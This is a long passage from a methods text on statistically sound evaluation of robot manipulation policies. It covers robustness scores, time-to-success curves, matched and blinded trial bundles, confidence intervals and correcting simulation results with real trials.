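Signal temporal logic, the formal language introduced earlier for automatic scoring, can also produce a graded score. An example is the earlier formula for pushing a bowl without touching the table:

□((contact > 100) → (*z* > 0.25))

The formula yields a yes or no and also a number called its robustness, which is positive if the robot met the requirement and negative if it did not. The size of the number shows by how much the robot met or missed the requirement.

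*Video2STL* (2026) sets out the rules for calculating it. The margin of *z* > 0.25 is *z* − 0.25. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the whole trial. Since "if there is contact, the arm is high enough" is equivalent to "there is no contact, or the arm is high enough", the formula becomes

robustness = minimum over time of max(100 − contact, *z* − 0.25)

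The sensor reads about 20 when the arm touches nothing and more than 500 when it touches something. Suppose the arm pushes the bowl and its lowest height during contact is 0.27. Before contact, the larger margin is 100 − 20 = 80. During contact, the sensor margin is below −400, so the larger margin is the height margin, which is at least 0.27 − 0.25 = 0.02. The minimum over the trial is therefore 0.02, a narrow pass. If the arm had dipped to 0.24 during contact, the minimum would have been −0.01, a narrow failure.

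An arm that never touches the bowl scores 80, far more than the 0.02 for a good push. The formula mixes sensor units with height, so an average over trials would be meaningless. Kress-Gazit and colleagues plotted every trial instead, and the cluster near 80 helped them identify a policy that had missed the bowl nine times. A lab that wants to count a miss as a failure can add "and, at some time, contact > 100" to the formula. A miss then scores 20 − 100 = −80, and a good push still scores 0.02.

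Smoothness can be measured from the robot's movements alone. Kress-Gazit and colleagues used spectral arc length, which is calculated from how the speed of the arm's end varies over time and becomes more negative as the motion gets jerkier. Two successful pushes of a bowl by the same policy scored −2.72 and −11.13. In the first, the arm touched the bowl almost immediately and finished in 4 seconds. In the second, it moved back and forth above the bowl before pushing it and took 15 seconds.

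### Time to success in PhAIL

In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) based an entire evaluation on time. A single Franka arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries one at a time from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy trained four policies (π0.5, GR00T N1.6, ACT and SmolVLA) on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours in total, with largely default settings, so the results do not show the best that each policy could do. Software chose at random which policy ran next, and the operator was not told which. In 396 of the roughly 995 trials, a person steered the same arm by remote control to provide a human reference.

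Each trial contained several objects and allowed 30 seconds per object. The quantity of interest is *T*, the time from one successful placement to the next, or from the start of the trial to the first placement. The time-to-success curve gives the probability that a placement takes no longer than *t* seconds:

*F*(*t*) = P(*T* ≤ *t*)

A success rate measured with a 30-second limit is one point on this curve, *F*(30). The other points show what the success rate would be under other limits.

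When a placement ends in a hard failure, such as an object lost outside the workspace or a safety stop, Arkhangelskiy sets *T* = ∞. The robot will never finish that placement, so hard failures keep the curve below 1 however long anyone waits. A robot that times out, however, might have succeeded a few seconds later, so *T* is known only to exceed the time observed. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

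The Kaplan–Meier estimator is a standard way to combine these cases. Suppose a robot makes five attempts at the mug task. Three succeed, after 10, 20 and 40 seconds. One runs out of time at 30 seconds, and one ends with the mug smashed on the floor. The estimated success curve rises to 0.2 at 10 seconds and 0.4 at 20. By 40 seconds, only two attempts remain in the calculation, the one about to succeed and the one that smashed the mug. One of the two succeeds, so the curve rises by half of the remaining 0.6, to 0.7, and stays there. The plain success rate would be 60%. The estimator in effect gives the interrupted attempt a half chance of success, because one of the two attempts still in the calculation after 30 seconds succeeded.

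This assumes that an interrupted attempt would have gone much like others that lasted at least as long. The assumption fails when a robot is stuck in a loop, which matters here because timeouts were every policy's most common type of failure, occurring in 64% to 89% of trials.

Arkhangelskiy's headline measure is human-relative throughput. It starts from the average time per placement, counting anything longer than 240 seconds as 240:

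average time = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − *F*(*t*)) d*t*

This is the area above the curve. A hard failure adds the full 240 seconds. For each object, human-relative throughput is the human's average time divided by the policy's. The published figure is the average of these ratios over the four objects.

| | Average time | Human-relative throughput (95% interval) | Placed within 30 s | Chance of beating the human's time |
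|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | – | – |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% (12.2–15.7) | 47% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% (12.0–15.2) | 51% | 9.5% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% (9.2–13.2) | 44% | 13.4% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% (5.7–7.5) | – | 2.7% |

The best policies were therefore about seven times slower than the human, but remote control slows people down. In the PhAIL launch post of March 2026, a person moved 1,331 objects an hour by hand and 330 by controlling the robot remotely, while the best policy moved 64.

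Three different policies rank first in the table, depending on the column. π0.5 leads on human-relative throughput, GR00T on average time and on placements within 30 seconds, and ACT on the chance of beating the human's time. Arkhangelskiy presents this as evidence that no single summary is enough. The changes in order between π0.5 and GR00T support that only weakly, because their throughput intervals are almost the same and the tests detected no difference between them.

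ACT's lead is more informative. The human usually finishes in about ten seconds, so only a policy's fastest placements can beat the human. ACT had more very fast placements but was slower on average, and the average matters more to someone running a packing line. Even the evidence for ACT's lead is modest, because the intervals for ACT and π0.5 overlap slightly, and ACT won only 51% of the time when Arkhangelskiy compared the two policies' times directly.

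### Comparing whole curves

To test whether two policies differ, Arkhangelskiy used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between their curves:

*D* = max over *t* of |*F*_A(*t*) − *F*_B(*t*)|

If policy A has finished 60% of placements by 20 seconds and policy B 40%, and this is the largest gap between the curves, *D* is 0.2. Arkhangelskiy calculated *D* for each of the four objects and averaged the values. To see how large a gap chance would produce, Arkhangelskiy pooled the two policies' trials and repeatedly drew two random groups from the pool. The groups were made of whole trials because placements within a trial tend to be similar. In checks where no real difference existed, the test gave a false positive about 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

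*PhAIL* claims that the curve test needs roughly thirty times fewer trials than a test of success rates. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rate takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of trials per object, while the curve test takes 25 to 45 trials per policy and object. Both figures are for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The first figure looks too high. Let Δ be the difference in success rates and *d* the share of pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. The paper's formula for the number of pairs is then

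*N* ≈ (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − Δ²))² / Δ²

With Δ = 0.05 and the paper's values for *d* (0.10 and 0.25), this gives about 310 and 780 pairs, roughly half the published numbers. That difference alone cuts the saving to around fifteenfold.

The two calculations also assume gaps of different sizes. The success-rate test has to detect a gap of 5 points, while the largest gaps between the curves averaged 12 to 18 points. With Δ = 0.15 and *d* = 0.25, the formula gives about 85 pairs, two to three times as many trials as the curve test needs. However, the three closest policies differed by only 3 to 7 points at 30 seconds, so 5 points is a realistic gap at that time limit. The curve test has an advantage because it uses the widest gap, and that advantage would be much smaller for policies whose curves differ by a similar amount throughout. Arkhangelskiy acknowledges that the ratio depends on the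 chosen success-rate test and the shapes of the curves.

Each trial also gave the curve test about 4.4 placement times, whereas the success-rate formula counts one yes or no per trial. Some of the reduction in trials therefore comes from putting several objects in the bin, which would also help a test of success rates.

A fairer comparison applies every test to the same data. Arkhangelskiy repeatedly drew small samples from the collected trials and counted how often each test found a difference. The curve test found one in at least 80% of samples with 25 trials per object for GR00T against ACT, and with 30 for π0.5 against ACT. Tests of success within 30 or 60 seconds did not reach 80% for either pair. This supports a real advantage for the curve test, but the method treats every gap in the collected data as real, including gaps due to chance, so it probably overstates the power of all the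 tests. For π0.5 against GR00T, the curve test found a difference in 63% of samples of 30 but no significant difference in the full data. When one policy was much worse, as SmolVLA was, five trials per object were enough for the success-rate test, while the curve test sometimes needed ten.

The curve test can detect any difference between two curves, but it cannot show which policy is better. Ranking policies by the widest gap between their curves can be circular: Arkhangelskiy constructs three curves in which A is ahead of B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A. The ranking has to come from a summary such as average time, but when Arkhangelskiy tested average time directly, it too fell short of 80% for all three close pairs with 30 trials per object. The curve test therefore reduces the number of trials needed to show that two policies behave differently, but a lab still needs more trials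 to show that one is faster on average.

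## Keeping the scene the same for every policy

A test sensitive enough to separate two similar policies is also sensitive to any difference between the scenes they faced. Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn that a lab could by chance test one policy mainly from easy starting arrangements and the other mainly from hard ones. In the shirt-folding trials described earlier, both policies always succeeded from three of the five arrangements, but from the other two the first policy succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts and the second in 5 of 10. Tested from the same mix of arrangements, they scored 72% and 80% overall. If the first policy had faced only the easy arrangements and the second only the hard ones, they would have scored 100% and 50%. With the arrangements swapped, they would have scored 30% and 100%.

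Failures can be even more concentrated than this. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a policy in simulation 50 times from each of 80 starts on a task of fitting a nut over a peg. It succeeded in 86% of trials overall, but the hardest quarter of the starts produced 95% of the failures, so the success rate was about 47% from the hard starts and 99% from the rest. A lab that draws ten starts at random from such a mixture has a 24% chance of getting at most one hard start and a 22% chance of getting four or more. The expected success rate is about 94% with one hard start and about 78% with four.

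### How unequal starts reverse a ranking

Suppose a lab tests an old version of the mug policy on Monday and a new version on Tuesday. A different person sets out the mug on Tuesday and more often leaves the handle pointing away from the gripper, which makes the mug harder to grasp.

| | Handle towards gripper | Handle away | All trials | With equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12 of 15 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 50% |
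| New version | 5 of 5 (100%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 70% |

The new version did better from both kinds of start, but the lab would report that it is ten points worse.

To see why more trials would not help, let *w*(*s*) be the share of a policy's trials that begin from start *s*, and *p*(*s*) its chance of success from there. Then

expected gap = Σ [*w*_new(*s*) · *p*_new(*s*) − *w*_old(*s*) · *p*_old(*s*)]

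where the sum runs over the starts. The number of trials does not appear. Running more of them only brings the measured gap closer to this expected gap, which here has the wrong sign. With 20 trials per policy, a rough 95% interval for the old version's lead runs from −20 to +40 points, so a careful reader would draw no conclusion. With 2,000 trials per policy in the same proportions, it would run from 7 to 13 points, and the lab would be confident in the wrong ranking.

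If both policies face the same mixture of starts, the formula becomes

expected gap = Σ *w*(*s*) · [*p*_new(*s*) − *p*_old(*s*)]

and a policy that is better from every start comes out ahead on average, whatever the mixture. If each policy is better from some of the starts, the mixture still decides which one wins, so a lab has to justify its choice of starts even when it matches them perfectly.

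### Changes that nobody intended

A scene can change even when the objects go back to the same places. After a reorganisation of their lab, Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested one of the shirt-folding policies twice from each of four arrangements, and it failed all eight times. It had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from the same four arrangements, including all ten trials from two of them. If its success rate were still 65%, the probability of eight straight failures would be about 1 in 4,400. They suspected that something in the surroundings had changed, but they don't identify what. Because the arrangements matched, they could rule out an unlucky set of starting arrangements as the cause.

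Bose and Kuang (2021), in *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*, measured this kind of drift over a longer period at Google. Two robots moved identical foam dice from one bin to another in about 33,000 trials over more than five months, using the same software and policy. They divided the trials into consecutive periods and compared each with the last two weeks. Nothing had deliberately changed, so nearly all the 95% confidence intervals for the difference should have included zero, but only one did. Someone who mistook the periods for different policies would have concluded that the policy from weeks 13–14 was the best and the one from weeks 9–10 the worst.

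When Bose and Kuang instead assigned the same trials to groups at random, the differences disappeared. Shuffling makes that outcome almost certain, so the evidence is the variation between consecutive periods. Bose and Kuang list knocks to the robots, wear, lighting and battery charge as possible causes, but don't separate their effects.

In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy recorded the effect of changing the positions of the external camera and the bin that the robot had to fill. Each could stand on the left or the right, and when they stood on opposite sides, the other bin partly blocked the camera's view of the one being filled.

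| Share of items completed | Camera and bin on same side | On opposite sides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 57.8% | 35.6% | 22.2 points |
| π0.5 | 51.1% | 45.0% | 6.1 points |
| ACT | 35.6% | 31.6% | 4.0 points |
| SmolVLA | 12.1% | 9.5% | 2.6 points |

GR00T leads π0.5 by about 7 points in one layout and trails it by about 9 in the other. A lab that gave each policy a different layout could have reported GR00T as 13 points ahead or 15 points behind. Arkhangelskiy avoided this by logging the layout of every trial and testing each policy nearly equally often in both layouts. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, and each GR00T and π0.5 rate comes from roughly 60 to 70 trials, so the reversal could be partly due to chance.

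In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark on low-cost arms, the front camera at one station was out of line for every policy except MolmoAct 2. A second camera still showed the whole scene, so the effect may have been small, but the results give no way to separate it from differences in policy quality. Some objects also wore down as testing went on.

Controlling the room light is not enough to control the images a policy receives, because the camera adjusts itself. In an experiment that Cowling describes in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), room light fell from about 520 to 45 lux, and four policies together went from 20 successes in 40 trials to 19. The front camera's images were only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19%, most likely because both cameras set their exposure automatically. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the policies would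 perform with dark images. The two light levels were also tested on consecutive days, and the data are compatible with a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate. The images taken in normal light were 47% more saturated than those in the training data, even though the light meter reading was about the same. Cowling recommends logging the camera settings and comparing the images with the training recordings.

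Camera position may deserve more attention than light. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, policies usually needed the wrist camera close to its normal position, but they still succeeded 90–100% of the time when the light intensity changed by a factor of 500.

The person placing the objects is another source of bias. Yakefu and colleagues had three kinds of tester set up the same two tasks. The people who had recorded the demonstrations tried to reproduce the same range of placements. Newcomers had only the written instructions, and their results were less stable. The policies' own developers got the best results. On a task with a box, one developer noticed which positions and angles tended to work and kept returning to them, though the placements still looked random. This can happen without cheating, because anyone who watches a robot fail repeatedly at the edge of the table will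 be tempted to put the next object nearer the middle.

### Testing in bundles

The remedy is to give every policy the same starts, close together in time, without letting the evaluator know which policy is next. For two versions of the mug policy and 20 starts, the procedure is:

1. Choose the 20 starts before either version runs, and photograph each one through the robot's camera.
2. Before a trial, match the mug, rack and other objects to the photograph with an image overlay.
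3. Run both versions from that start, restoring the scene between them. These two trials form a bundle. Then move on to the next start.
4. Let software choose the order within each bundle at random and hide the versions behind labels that it reshuffles for every bundle.
5. Have someone who did not collect the demonstrations place the objects and score the trials. Open the key to the labels only after the last bundle.

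This procedure closely follows the one in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* by Barreiros and colleagues. Ankile and colleagues add the reshuffled labels and the sealed key. Their operator works from a card showing each object's position and angle, rather than from an overlay.

Random order matters because conditions can change even within a bundle. If the old version always ran first, the new one would always get the warmer motors and the more tired evaluator. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) compares variants of one policy in this way and explains that drift in lighting, wear and the operator's attention then affects all the variants about equally.

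Hiding the policy's identity works better for placing objects than for scoring, because an evaluator may recognise a policy by the way it moves. For this reason, Arkhangelskiy could not blind the person who annotated the *PhAIL* videos. In a bundle of two, an evaluator who recognises the first policy also knows which one comes next. They can still do little to favour it when placing objects, because the overlay requires them to match a photograph.

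The overlay also makes it easier to use evaluators who did not record the demonstrations, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues want. In trials by Yakefu and colleagues, such evaluators got unstable results when they had only written instructions. With an overlay, the evaluator doesn't have to know what a typical start looks like, and results in those trials were more stable than with the experienced testers.

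A lab can randomise without matching. *PhAIL* did this and did not recreate the same object arrangement for each policy. Random order alone removes bias on average, but some policies can still get easier arrangements by chance, which adds noise. Arkhangelskiy considers blind random rotation within one session the most useful step in the protocol. Matching without a shared session is riskier. If Kress-Gazit and colleagues had tested one shirt-folding policy before the reorganisation and the other after it, identical arrangements would not have made the comparison fair.

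The main drawback is that the old policy has to run again in every new comparison. Reusing last month's figure or pooling figures from several days can distort the comparison. In one round of a nut-threading task, Ankile and colleagues tested two methods in a shared session, where one succeeded in 20 of 50 trials and the other in 31, a gap of 22 points. When they pooled these trials with others from sessions that tested only one of the two, the gap shrank to 13 points (49 and 62 of 100). Chance could explain much of that change, since the sessions also used different starts, but only the shared session compares the methods fairly. Bose and Kuang accept the need to rerun the old policy and note that one set of its trials can serve for several new policies tested alongside it.

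### Fair comparison and wider claims

Bundles protect the ranking of the policies but not their success rates. If the light is bad all day, every policy may score lower. A test can therefore be fair without being stable, as Yakefu and colleagues define those terms. A fair test preserves the order of the policies, and a stable test gives the same result for the same policy when someone repeats it.

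Even the ranking applies only to scenes like those in the test. A lab that fixes the table, lamp, mug and camera for 200 trials gets a clean comparison for that setup. The *PhAIL* layouts suggest that such a comparison may be a poor guide to how the policies would rank in another room. With the camera and bin on the same side throughout, a fair test would have favoured GR00T.

Yakefu and colleagues therefore argue against controlling everything. They match the objects but treat changing light and slow camera drift as disturbances that a good policy should handle. In support, they altered or partly covered the images from a typical run and found that the movements the policies proposed hardly changed. This is weak evidence because it concerns proposed movements for a single input, not completed tasks. The eight failures after the lab reorganisation are also evidence against their view. It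 is reasonable to expect robots to cope with such disturbances, but if a lab leaves the light uncontrolled and tests the policies on different days, the changes in light can affect one policy more than another.

Bundles allow both control and variety, because the scene only has to stay the same within a bundle. Between bundles, the mug lab can change the mug, the tablecloth, the lamp and the clutter. Each policy is still tested on every scene, and the average gap covers a wider range of conditions. *RoboArena* (2025) spreads its tests over many evaluators and lets them move the robot to a new place between comparisons, as long as they match the scene within each one.

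An average over mixed conditions can hide where a policy fails. If the lab changes the mug and the lamp together, it can't tell which caused a failure. Barreiros and colleagues kept such changes in separate conditions. One used the normal objects at a familiar robot station, another used the same arrangements at a station that had supplied no training data for the task, and a third used new objects and clutter. They chose these changes after informal tests and avoided ones that would make the policies fail from a large number of starts. That makes sense for ranking policies, but the resulting rates probably overstate how well the policies would handle an arbitrary change.

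The robot is also part of the scene. Two robots of the same model can differ in calibration and hardware, so *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested its policies on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 trials per task on each.

### Choosing and disclosing the starts

Starting scenes inside the training distribution test whether a policy has learned what its demonstrations covered. They should resemble the demonstrations without repeating them. Yakefu and colleagues set aside some demonstrations before training and use the first image from each as a photograph for the overlay. Ankile and colleagues use a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a range more evenly than random draws do. For the mug, it would spread the starting positions across the table and the possible handle angles.

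Starts can also become less reliable as a test when they are reused. *CLIFT* uses fixed layouts and trains the next round's policy on the test trials, so a rising success rate may partly reflect practice on those particular layouts. Ankile and colleagues avoided this problem on two of their tasks by drawing new starts for each round, but success rates from different rounds are then not directly comparable. On their third task, they waited until the end and tested all 15 policies together on one new set of starts.

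When a trial starts outside the training distribution, the lab should report which factor it changed and by how much. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) includes a condition that blurs only the main camera's image, so a lower success rate there can be attributed to the blur. Another condition introduces a pot with a small lid knob, which, as the paper acknowledges, changes the layout, the grasp and the length of the task at once. A failure there could come from any of the three. The paper also measures how far object positions in the first image of each trial are from those in the training data, which is more precise than labeling them "unseen".

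*GenPA* (2026) tests a robot that moves a connector from one port to another, and it states the range of starting positions to the centimetre. It reports separate results for the normal scene, for added clutter, and for a dark room lit only by a phone, with 50 trials of each, as well as the average of the three. The separate results are more useful because the average weights the three conditions equally, and a real workplace is unlikely to be dark a third of the time.

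Kress-Gazit and colleagues ask labs to show or describe the starting conditions, to state whether they meant them to fall inside or outside the training distribution, and to say whether they interleaved the policies or ran them on different days. A plot helped in their own bowl-pushing trials, where three policies had similar success rates (64%, 67% and 68%). It showed that the policies had started with the bowl in different positions.

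For the mug policy, a sufficient statement might be: "We tested both versions from the same 20 starts, spread evenly over the area and handle angles that the demonstrations covered. No start repeats a demonstration. We ran the trials in random order over two days, and the evaluator did not know which version was running. We separately report results from 20 more starts, with five mugs that do not appear in the training data. The camera settings, the list of starts and the first image of every trial are public." Readers can use the first images to check whether the mug was in its listed position.

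## Deciding how many trials to run

Matched starts make a comparison fair, but 20 trials still leave each version's success rate uncertain. If the mug policy's true rate is 80%, two labs with identical setups could easily record 14 and 18 successes out of 20. The number of trials a lab needs depends on how precise its claim has to be and on whether the claim is about one checkpoint, a class of objects or a training method.

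### The uncertainty of one rate

If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, the measured rate *p̂* = *k*/*n* varies from one set of *n* trials to the next. Its standard deviation, known as the standard error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The measured rate *p̂* lies within about 1.96 standard errors of the true rate *p* in 95% of experiments. The simplest 95% confidence interval is therefore *p̂* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from *p̂* because *p* is unknown. For nine successes in ten trials, this gives 71% to 109%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. For ten successes in ten, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the policy is certain to succeed every time.

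The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every value of *p* that satisfies

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The standard error now comes from each candidate *p* instead of from the measured rate. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

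For 9 successes in 10 trials, the interval is (1.092 ± 0.267) / 1.384, or about 60% to 98%. A policy that put nine of ten mugs on the rack could therefore have a true failure rate of 40%. For 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval is (0.919 ± 0.062) / 1.038, or about 83% to 94%.

The interval depends only on the number of successes and the number of trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) therefore includes a single table with the interval for every possible result out of ten, which readers can apply to any rate in the paper. The same formula gives these intervals for larger tests:

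| Trials | If half succeed | If 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24–76% | 60–98% |
| 20 | 30–70% | 70–97% |
| 50 | 37–63% | 79–96% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 83–94% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 87–93% |

### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval is an approximation, and it can contain the true rate less than 95% of the time when that rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the mug policy's true rate is 98.3% and a lab runs ten trials. The upper limit of the interval for 9 of 10 is 98.2%, so the interval contains the true rate only if all ten trials succeed, which happens about 84% of the time.

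The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, contains the true success rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Its limits come directly from binomial probabilities. The lower limit is the success rate *p* at which *k* or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the *p* at which *k* or fewer would have that probability. For 9 successes in 10 trials, the limits are 55.5% and 99.7%. Because the number of successes can only be a whole number, guaranteeing at least 95% coverage makes the interval somewhat wider.

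A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of *p* was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, the distribution after *k* successes in *n* trials is

*p* ~ Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1)

For 9 successes in 10 trials, the posterior distribution of the success rate has a mean of 83%, and its central 95% runs from 59% to 98%. It also gives probabilities that a confidence interval does not, such as the probability that the rate exceeds 80% (about 68% here). Abuelsamen notes that Barreiros and colleagues plotted these distributions for their policies instead of reporting confidence intervals.

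Wilson is a good default for reporting a research result. Clopper–Pearson is preferable when the rate is very high or when someone will rely on the guarantee, for example to accept or reject a system. The Bayesian version is useful when a decision needs a probability or a lab has earlier evidence to include. Earlier trials should count in full only if they took place under the same conditions, and the drift described in the previous section suggests they often didn't. With 90 successes in 100 trials, all three methods agree to within about a percentage point, so the choice matters mainly for small tests.

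### Planning numbers

A lab usually doesn't know the success rate in advance, so it should plan for 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. To get an interval of plus or minus *w*, it needs roughly

*n* ≈ 0.96 / *w*²

so halving the width takes four times as many trials. Using the Wilson formula, Abuelsamen calculates that a lab needs 21 trials for plus or minus 20 percentage points, 39 for 15 points, 93 for 10 points and 381 for 5 points. At the pace of the *RoboDojo* benchmark, a little over a minute per trial, 100 trials take about two hours and 381 take about seven, for a single condition.

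Many published tests use far fewer trials. In Abuelsamen's survey of multi-fingered hands, 39 papers report the number of real trials per condition; the median is 15 and the most common number is 10. *RoboLab*, the simulated benchmark, also uses ten trials per task. Because ten is so few, it reports totals over all its tasks and recommends at least 100 trials per task for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about a single task.

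Some purposes need fewer than 100 trials and others need more. Twenty are enough to show that a policy that never works has not become reliable. A lab that wants to show a success rate above 80% could do so with 90 successes in 100 trials, but not quite with 45 in 50, where the interval starts at 79%. Even with 90 in 100, the failure rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%, which is a wide range for planning how often a person must help the robot. Comparing two policies takes a separate calculation, because two rates that are each accurate to within ten points are not precise enough to establish a ten-point difference.

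These numbers also assume that the lab fixes *n* before it starts. Stopping as soon as the rate looks good makes an ordinary interval unreliable. A lab that wants to stop early can use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every trial, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true rate. When a paper reports many results, some of its intervals will probably be wrong. Abuelsamen gives the example of twelve methods tested on seven measures. About four of the 84 intervals would exclude the true value by chance.

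### What counts as one trial

Suppose the robot puts away four mugs in each of 25 trials. The lab has 100 outcomes, but a badly placed camera or a poor first grasp can spoil all four mugs in a trial. If ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same trial and *m* is the number of outcomes per trial, the equivalent number of independent outcomes is

effective *n* = total outcomes / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

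With ρ = 0.5, the 100 mugs give as much information as 40 independent ones, and the interval for a success rate near 50% is plus or minus 15 points instead of 10. If all four mugs in a trial always succeeded or failed together, the 100 would give only as much information as 25. Video frames are an extreme case, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A lab can avoid estimating ρ by calculating one score for each trial and using the spread of the 25 scores to calculate the interval.

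How precisely a lab can estimate success on unfamiliar objects depends mainly on how many objects it tests. For 20 objects with five trials each, Abuelsamen puts the uncertainty near 20 points, despite the 100 trials, and calculates that a claim accurate to ten points needs about 93 objects. Both figures assume the worst case, in which the robot always succeeds with some objects and always fails with the others. If the success rates for individual objects instead average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, the variance formula from the IKEA shelf benchmark gives about plus or minus 15 points for 20 objects. Testing 100 different objects once each would reduce that to about 10 points with the same number of trials. Of the 40 papers in the survey that state a number of unseen objects, half used ten or fewer.

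**Training methods.** Cowling's four SmolVLA training runs (3, 9, 3 and 6 successes out of 10) pool to 21 in 40, for a Wilson interval of 37% to 67%. That interval would be right for the average of these four policies, but it is much too narrow for the training method, which was sampled only four times. An interval calculated from the four rates, using the *t* distribution for small samples, is about 7% to 98%.

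Running more trials per policy would hardly make the average success rate more precise. The four policies' true success rates appear to have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, after subtracting the variation expected from ten-trial tests. The standard error of their average is about 14 points. Testing each policy 100 times would lower it only to about 13, while training 16 policies and testing each ten times would lower it to about 7. Four policies are too few to estimate these figures precisely, but training more policies would clearly help more than running more trials on each.

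Under Abuelsamen's proposed protocol, labs do three training runs and report the range of results, because three are too few for an interval. *LLMs as MDP Designers* reports ten trials, each of which repeats the whole process of generating a training setup and training a policy, so its intervals describe the method. Repeating training this many times is impractical for a large vision-language-action model that takes weeks to train. A lab with one training run can still report a precise rate for its checkpoint, as long as it doesn't present the rate as a property of the method.

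### Lower bounds from few trials

Someone deciding whether to deploy a policy cares mostly about how low its success rate might be. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) calculate a lower bound on that rate, a value that lies below the true rate with a chosen confidence such as 95%.

Clopper–Pearson can supply such a bound, but it is lower than necessary because success counts are whole numbers. Vincent and colleagues remove the steps by adding a random number *U* between 0 and 1 to the count. For *k* successes, the bound is the value of *p* at which

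P(fewer than *k* successes) + *U* · P(exactly *k* successes) = 0.95

Setting *U* to zero gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. With a random *U*, the confidence is exactly 95%, and no other method with that confidence gives a bound that tends to be closer to the true rate. But the same result can then yield different bounds. For 9 successes in 10 trials, the bound can fall anywhere from 61% to 74%, depending on the draw. This range narrows with more trials. A lab could be tempted to draw again for a better bound, so it should generate *U* once and publish it.

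A lab can also use the method to calculate how many trials it needs, once it decides how far the bound may fall below the true success rate on average. Vincent and colleagues take the worst case of this average shortfall over all possible true rates. With 50 trials and 95% confidence, it is 11.8 percentage points. For progress scores, they bound the whole distribution, because a good average can hide a long tail of bad trials.

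They tested the method on a real robot whose policy had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. When they added another red object, the policy succeeded in 4 of 50 trials, which gave a lower bound of 3.5% on its success rate. When they instead added objects that were not red, it succeeded in 38 of 50, for a lower bound of 64.1%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the policy for the second setting at 95% confidence.

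Each bound applies only to the environment where the trials were run, although the paper's title might suggest that it carries over to new ones. A lab that tested only the second setting would have had a valid bound of 64.1% but no warning of the 8% success rate in the first. To handle distribution shift, the method requires new trials in the shifted environment. Vincent and colleagues argue that people are poor at guessing which changes matter, and their simulations support this. Changing the object's colour did no harm when the robot lifted a cube, but changing the colours of a can and the floor made another policy perform much worse.

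The bound assumes independent trials under constant conditions, so Vincent and colleagues warn against testing while sunset changes the light and against continuing until enough trials have succeeded. They advise writing down in advance how many trials to run and how to choose the starts.

### Correcting simulated results with real trials

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but running more of them only measures the simulated success rate more precisely. Abuelsamen reports that on one task, the automated testing system AutoEval recorded 6 successes in 50 simulated trials and 47 in 50 real ones for the same policy. A million simulated trials would have given a very narrow interval around a rate near 12%. The simulation's error is the difference between simulated and real results, so measuring it requires real trials.

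Simulators can still rank policies well. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), the correlation between simulated and real success rates stabilized once each policy had run from 200 simulated starting states. But the correlation would be just as high if every simulated rate were 20 points too low.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to measure the simulator's error and correct for it. The statistical method, prediction-powered inference, works as follows:

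1. Draw *n* + *N* setups, each a combination of object and starting position, from the population of interest.
2. Build a simulated copy of every setup and run the policy in all of them.
3. Choose *n* of the setups at random and run the policy there on the real robot too.
4. In those *n* pairs, subtract each simulated score from the real one and average the differences.
5. Add that average to the mean simulated score over all *n* + *N* setups.

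If *Y*ᵢ is the real score and *f*ᵢ the simulated one, the estimate is

(1/*n*) Σ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) + (1/(*n* + *N*)) Σ *f*ᵢ

where the first sum covers the pairs and the second covers every setup. An interval for this estimate then has to allow for uncertainty in both terms.

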